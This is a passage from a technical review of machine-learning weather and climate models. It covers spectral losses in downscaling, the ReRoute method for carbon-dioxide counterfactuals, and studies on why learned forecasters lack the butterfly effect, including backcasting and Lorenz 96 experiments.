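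A loss on the output can be tested in a new place too. Saccardi, Pierzyna and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models*, studied downscaling, which turns coarse weather maps into detailed ones. They trained networks on Central Europe to convert ERA5 data at 25 km into winds and temperatures at 5.5 km. Some versions had an extra loss that compares the power spectrum of the output with that of the real map and gives the most weight to small scales. Then they tested all the versions on two regions absent from the training data. The results for one of their ensemble networks were:

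| RMSE, without → with the spectral loss | Eastward wind (m/s) | Temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Central Europe | 0.977 → 0.982 | 0.855 → 0.853 |
| Iberia and Morocco | 1.407 → 1.398 | 1.937 → 1.857 |
| Northern Scandinavia | 1.258 → 1.156 | 1.677 → 1.835 |

Wind errors in Scandinavia fell by 8%, but temperature errors there rose by 9%. Errors in both new regions stayed well above those in Central Europe. Part of that gap may reflect harder terrain rather than rules tied to Central Europe. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it includes no network trained in either new region.

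The loss had a clearer effect on physical consistency. In Central Europe, it brought the spectra of the wind's vorticity and divergence closer to the real ones. But the improvement in new places was small and uneven, as one would expect from a constraint on the output.

### Giving carbon dioxide a known route into the model

If a suspect input also has a real effect, deleting the input removes that effect along with the spurious correlation. Carbon dioxide, for example, has risen along with sea temperature, so a climate emulator can use it as a stand-in for warmer oceans. This probably explains why ACE2 lost much of its near-surface warming when its developers held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level. One remedy is to run a physics-based model with random carbon dioxide levels and train the emulator on the results, but this takes a lot of computation and introduces the physics-based model's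 errors.

Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments*, use known physics instead. Their method, ReRoute, starts with a trained emulator G and changes how it receives one input s:

forecast = G(x, s₀, z) + Γ(s₀, s)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, and z contains the other external conditions, such as sea temperature. The emulator now always receives the reference value s₀, so it cannot use changes in s as a stand-in for anything else. The real value of s enters only through Γ, a fixed formula for its immediate physical effect, which for carbon dioxide is the change in heating from radiation. The researchers then train the emulator a little further on its original data, so that it learns to attribute the rest of the warming to the other inputs.

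In the two-input case, the by-product has no effect on the rain, so Γ would be zero. Fixing X2 and retraining would then give X1 a weight of 1/2, the same result as deleting X2, and the error would be 0.50 both before and after the link breaks.

Yao and colleagues first tested ReRoute on a simulated substance that drifts and spreads in a flow, where they could calculate the exact response. ReRoute cut the error in the response by up to 89.6%, including in forecasts ten times as long as those used in the extra training. They then applied it to emulators from the ACE2 family, in simulations where carbon dioxide and sea temperature no longer moved together. When the mismatch between the two was severe, the overall climate error fell by 18.2–31.8%, and skill under ordinary conditions stayed about the same.

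Nobody knows the correct answer for an emulator trained on ERA5, because the real atmosphere never had warm oceans with 1940s carbon dioxide levels. With carbon dioxide fixed, ReRoute kept substantially more of the warming that the observed oceans imply.

The researchers also proved that the method can recover the correct response from ordinary data, and a computer has checked the core of the proof. The proof requires that the input affect the rest of the system only through the known formula Γ, and that the past data vary enough to show how the system responds. A developer must also know beforehand which input is the problem. Γ describes how an input acts on the forecast, which is the kind of knowledge the output constraint Z = 2Y lacked.

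Other developers try to learn the causal structure from the data. The emulator in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) combines a causal model with physical guidance. It produced stable long projections and could run what-if experiments. Learning causal structure matters for climate projections because flexible emulators may overfit correlations that hold only in the training scenarios, as *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) notes.

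### Applying these methods to a global forecaster

None of these studies removed a suspected spurious dependence from a leading global forecasting model, such as GraphCast or AIFS, and then tested whether it was gone. The repair used in the convection scheme would be difficult to copy. In that model, the solver tracks humidity at every height, so the network can omit some of those values from its inputs. A purely learned forecaster has no solver, so it would have to forecast humidity at 200 hPa without its current value as an input, or stop forecasting it.

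Latitude, longitude and date are easier to remove because the forecaster does not predict them. They also affect the weather through quantities that developers can calculate. The date acts through sunlight, and latitude through sunlight and the Earth's rotation. Longitude has no effect once the network receives the terrain, the surface and the position of the Sun as inputs. Developers could therefore train two versions of a forecaster, one with the coordinates and date and one with sunlight and the rotation term f in their place.

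Researchers could then compare the versions with two existing tests, one that rotates the whole world by 180° of longitude and one that starts from January weather with June sunshine. If the second version's forecast did not simply rotate with the world, something else in its design, such as its mesh or position encoding, would be tying it to fixed places on the map. If it passed the rotation test, it could still be recognizing places from their coastlines and mountains, because the rotation moves those along with the weather.

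## Would more physics make the forecasts worse?

Physics penalties, conservation corrections and built-in solvers are all based on the assumption that missing physics makes a learned forecaster worse. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues dispute part of this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They argue that learned forecasters predict large-scale weather so well partly because their training data leave out the small, fast motions that make errors grow. If they are right, a forecaster that behaved more like the real atmosphere could give worse forecasts.

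### The butterfly effect in the strict sense

In research on predictability, "butterfly effect" means that the smaller an error is, the faster it grows. This is narrower than the common use of the term for any tiny change that leads to a large one later.

This difference determines whether weather forecasts have a limit. If every error doubled once a day, whatever its size, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Each further 1,000-fold improvement would add another ten days, without limit.

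Errors in the atmosphere behave differently, as Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny errors grow fastest in thunderstorms, and within 6 to 12 hours two atmospheres that started almost identical have unrelated clouds. The differences then spread outwards and come into geostrophic balance. After about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

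A sum shows why this sets a limit. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from large weather systems to the whole globe, four days to grow to the size of those systems from the next smaller scale, two days for the scale below that, and so on. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, stays below 16 days, however small the error is at the start.

Nobody can observe this directly, because it would take a second Earth, identical except for one tiny change. Researchers infer it from theory and physics-based simulations.

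### What learned forecasters do with tiny errors

Selz and Craig first tested a learned forecaster in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). They ran Pangu-Weather and ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model, from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's analyses. In ICON, run on a grid fine enough to resolve large thunderstorms, the variance of the wind across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it only tripled in three days and ended up about 100,000 times too small.

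When the starting states differed by as much as real analyses do, the two models were much closer, with Pangu-Weather's variance after three days about half of ICON's.

In 2026 they repeated the test with six learned models and with ICON on several grids. They also estimated the limit of predictability that each model implied, defined as the time the variance takes to reach a quarter of its maximum, however small the starting differences.

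| Model | Fast early growth? | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, grids of 20 to 80 km | Yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | No | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | No | None |
| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Yes, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GraphCast on graphics processors | Yes, from numerical noise | About 15 days |

The noise probably comes from rounding, since these models calculate with fewer digits on graphics processors. It does not behave like the butterfly effect, because the early differences in the noisy models were spread fairly evenly over the globe, whereas those in ICON appeared where it was raining.

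Selz and Craig conclude that the training data are the cause. Every analysis differs from the true atmosphere about 1,000 times as much as the starting states in their experiments differed from each other, so the archive contains no information on how such tiny differences grow. This would also explain why NeuralGCM failed despite its solver, because its network learns to correct the solver towards the same analyses. Blurring cannot be the whole reason, because the 80 km version of ICON was about as smooth as most of the learned models and still showed the effect.

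The evidence comes from one starting date in June 2021, chosen for its strong thunderstorms. Selz and Craig know of no harm to daily forecasts so far, and they estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when errors in the starting conditions fall to about a tenth of today's. Chen and colleagues studied learned ensembles from the same date and found that, at scales of thousands of kilometres, the ensembles' spread soon matched that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

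The missing effect does matter for anyone who uses a learned model to study the limit. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) describes a new model as a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory. Accurate forecasts of real weather six weeks ahead would be evidence for that claim, but slow error growth inside a learned model would not, because Pangu-Weather and Aurora show it too.

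### Training a network to predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues approached the same puzzle differently. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data. In each pair, one network predicted the next state of the atmosphere and the other predicted the previous state, a task they call backcasting.

On ERA5, the forecasts of the 500 hPa surface stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5 days. "Skilful" means that the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal was above 0.6.

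It is surprising that backcasts work at all. Friction and mixing erase differences in the atmosphere, so a calculation run backwards has to restore them, which magnifies every error. Suppose a quantity loses half its value each day. If today's value is wrong by 1, the calculated value for yesterday is wrong by 2, and the value for ten days ago is wrong by 1,024. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of a simplified atmosphere backwards, the solution blew up almost at once.

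A network estimates which earlier state most likely led to the present one, rather than running the equations backwards, and randomness makes that much easier. Suppose a quantity that halves each day also receives random kicks that keep its typical size steady. The best guess for tomorrow is half of today's value, and so is the best guess for yesterday, because an unusually high value today is probably partly due to a kick. Errors therefore shrink in both directions. The small motions missing from the training data act on the large-scale weather much like these kicks.

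The backcasts were still worse than the forecasts, which suggests that some of the atmosphere's irreversibility remains in the data. On ERA5, the gap was largest in the tropics, where heating and rain make the atmosphere less reversible. For wind at 250 hPa, the forecasts stayed skilful 1.9 times as long as the backcasts in the tropics and 1.4 times as long in the northern mid-latitudes.

A model can generate a plausible history of a weather event that differs from what happened. Lin and colleagues used cBottle's video version to generate 1,000 histories that all ended in the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021. Every history began 0.4 to 5.8 °C warmer than ERA5 and stayed warm, whereas the real heat built up quickly over three days. The model's ordinary forecasts of the event also underestimated the day-to-day warming, so the problem was not limited to running the model backwards.

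### Twelve networks and a simplified atmosphere

To find out why learned models forecast well, backcast at all and miss the butterfly effect, the researchers needed a system in which they knew every detail. They used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a standard test case for chaos. It has eight slow variables X, which stand for large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables Y, which stand for small-scale processes such as clouds:

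dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Y₁ + … + Y₃₂)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

The products pass energy between neighbouring variables, and the constant push of 20 keeps the system moving. The terms −Xᵢ and −10 Yⱼ act like friction, which is ten times stronger on the fast variables. The last term in each equation links the two scales. One unit of time conventionally stands for about five days of weather.

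The researchers trained 12 networks, six to forecast and six to backcast, with the same design and squared-error loss. Only the training data differed. Some networks received all 264 variables and others only the eight slow ones, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the numerical solver. Coarse-graining means removing variables or time steps, and all real weather archives are heavily coarse-grained.

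Like real learned forecasters, the networks trained on the coarsest data made accurate forecasts, backcast with some skill and showed no butterfly effect. In the networks trained on complete data, backcasts diverged and tiny errors grew quickly, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

| Forecasting network's training data | Growth rate of tiny errors in X, per day | Error in X after one pass |
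|---|---|---|
| None (the true equations) | 4.4 | – |
| X and Y, every solver step | 5.4 | 0.038 |
| X only, every solver step | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| X only, every tenth step | 0.6 | 0.048 |

A growth rate of 4.4 multiplies an error by about 80 in a day, while a rate of 0.6 nearly doubles it. Without the fast variables, errors grew slowly even when the network trained on every solver step.

All the networks in the experiment used squared error, so averaging over possible outcomes cannot by itself remove the butterfly effect. The data came straight from the equations, so the effect can disappear without the errors in weather analyses that Selz and Craig blame. Networks trained on PlaSim, a simple climate model that uses no observations, also lacked the effect.

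### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

A similar comparison is possible with a real forecaster, Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its developers meant the long steps to cover most of a forecast and the short ones to fill the gaps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, without further training. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0.

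As the step got shorter, tiny errors also grew faster. In the 1-hour network they grew first at small scales and then spread to larger ones, nearly as fast as in ICON, but the researchers do not claim that this is the real butterfly effect. The largest early growth did not necessarily occur where it was raining, and at the smallest scales the differences became larger than is possible in the real atmosphere. The researchers left out latitudes beyond 60 degrees, where the short-step networks can become unstable.

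### How missing detail could help

The researchers' explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small-scale processes on the large-scale weather. It does not have to predict individual clouds, so errors in predicting them cannot spread to the rest of the forecast.

A physics-based model uses formulas called parameterizations to estimate the average effect of processes it cannot resolve, and these formulas are a leading source of its errors. A finer grid reduces the model's reliance on them, which usually improves the forecast. But it also resolves more small motions, whose errors grow quickly, and each refinement improves large-scale accuracy less than the one before.

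This could help explain why learned forecasting works with so little data. Older studies assumed that a data-driven forecaster would have to find a close match to today's weather in the archive, and one estimated that this would take 10³⁰ years of data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that such estimates need revising, because a coarse atmosphere is more predictable than the full one. They add that neural networks generalize far better than a search for matches.

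Modelers have long left out real physics to get better forecasts. Many physics-based models use equations that exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation to simulate and have almost no effect on the weather. Small-scale motions, by contrast, do affect the weather, and their average effect may change with the climate.

For this reason, Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider the missing detail an advantage in forecasting large-scale weather but a fault in climate simulation. Developers often train climate emulators on data averaged to about 100 km, and sometimes on daily averages. Such emulators can reproduce the statistics of their training simulation. But the researchers cite a study in which simplified learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce the response to an outside influence, which a climate projection has to get right.

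They call the content of the training data "the ingredient that no architecture or loss function can substitute for". They reason that a network's design and loss affect how well it learns from the data, but cannot recover what the data never contained. They point out that neither NeuralGCM, with its built-in solver, nor Aurora, with its huge and varied training set, shows the butterfly effect.

Theory suggests that memory of earlier states and randomness can represent part of the effect of scales missing from a model. Ensemble forecasting models already use randomness, though not always realistically. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports a systematic, noise-like error in GenCast at the mesoscale, the range between single storms and large weather systems. Chen and colleagues suspect that energy builds up at small scales in GenCast and the AIFS ensemble because both add noise that is unrelated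 from one point to the next.

### How strong the evidence is

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to this argument yet, but the study's own numbers give some reason to doubt the trade-off between realism and skill.

In the Lorenz 96 experiment, after a single pass with steps of the same length, the error in X was already six to seven times as large for the networks with complete data as for those that received only X. A single solver step is too short for error growth to explain this, and complete data contain everything needed for a perfect forecast, so these networks had learned X less well. One likely reason is that X makes up only eight of the 264 variables in their loss. The sevenfold loss of accuracy therefore combines fast error growth with poorer learning, and the experiment does not separate the two.

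The experiment may also underestimate the value of coarse data, because its forecasts began from exact values of the fast variables. In a real forecast, nobody knows the initial state of every cloud, so tracking clouds would help less.

Accumulated error is a simpler possible explanation for the Pangu-Weather result. Every pass adds some error, and the developers trained each network on single steps only. The 24-hour network reaches its limit after about nine passes and the 1-hour network after 48. A network with shorter steps could therefore lose skill sooner even if its data contained no more of the butterfly effect.

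NeuralGCM takes many short steps a day but was trained on forecasts of several days, which suggests that short steps need not harm a forecast. Training the 1-hour Pangu-Weather network the same way would help settle the question. If it regained its skill while tiny errors still grew quickly, the trade-off would be much weaker than it looks.

### What follows for physics-informed training

The argument is about how errors grow, which most physics-informed methods do not try to change. Hydrostatic balance and the conservation of air and water hold for large-scale weather as well as for small-scale motions, so a network can obey them without predicting individual clouds. The argument is therefore compatible with the gains from the hydrostatic penalty in ten-day forecasts and from the conservation corrections in FuXi's rain forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested neither a physics penalty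 nor a conservation correction.

Losses that restore small-scale energy often raise RMSE because it penalizes a misplaced feature twice, once where the feature was forecast and once where it occurred, not because errors grow faster. Sharper forecasts also do not restore the butterfly effect. GenCast keeps nearly realistic energy down to wavelengths of about 300 km, but Selz and Craig still found no physical growth of tiny errors in it.

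A penalty or a correction on coarse fields is therefore unlikely to produce realistic error growth. Selz and Craig suggest training on ensembles of detailed physics-based simulations that start from almost identical states, but they say such a network would work only for starting differences of the size it was trained on and would probably be of little use for daily forecasting.

The study did not test for spurious correlations, but missing variables could lead a network to learn them. In the two-input case, the by-product mattered only because the forecaster did not receive C, the true cause of the rain. Coarse data leave out such causes, so a network has to rely on whatever accompanies them. More complete data could therefore reduce the reliance on spurious correlations, even if errors then grew faster.

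Researchers could check this with little computation in the Lorenz 96 system. They could train networks on coarse and on complete data with the constant forcing at 20, then test them with stronger forcing as a stand-in for a changed climate. If the coarse networks lost more accuracy than the complete ones, the average effects they relied on would have been valid only for the training conditions.
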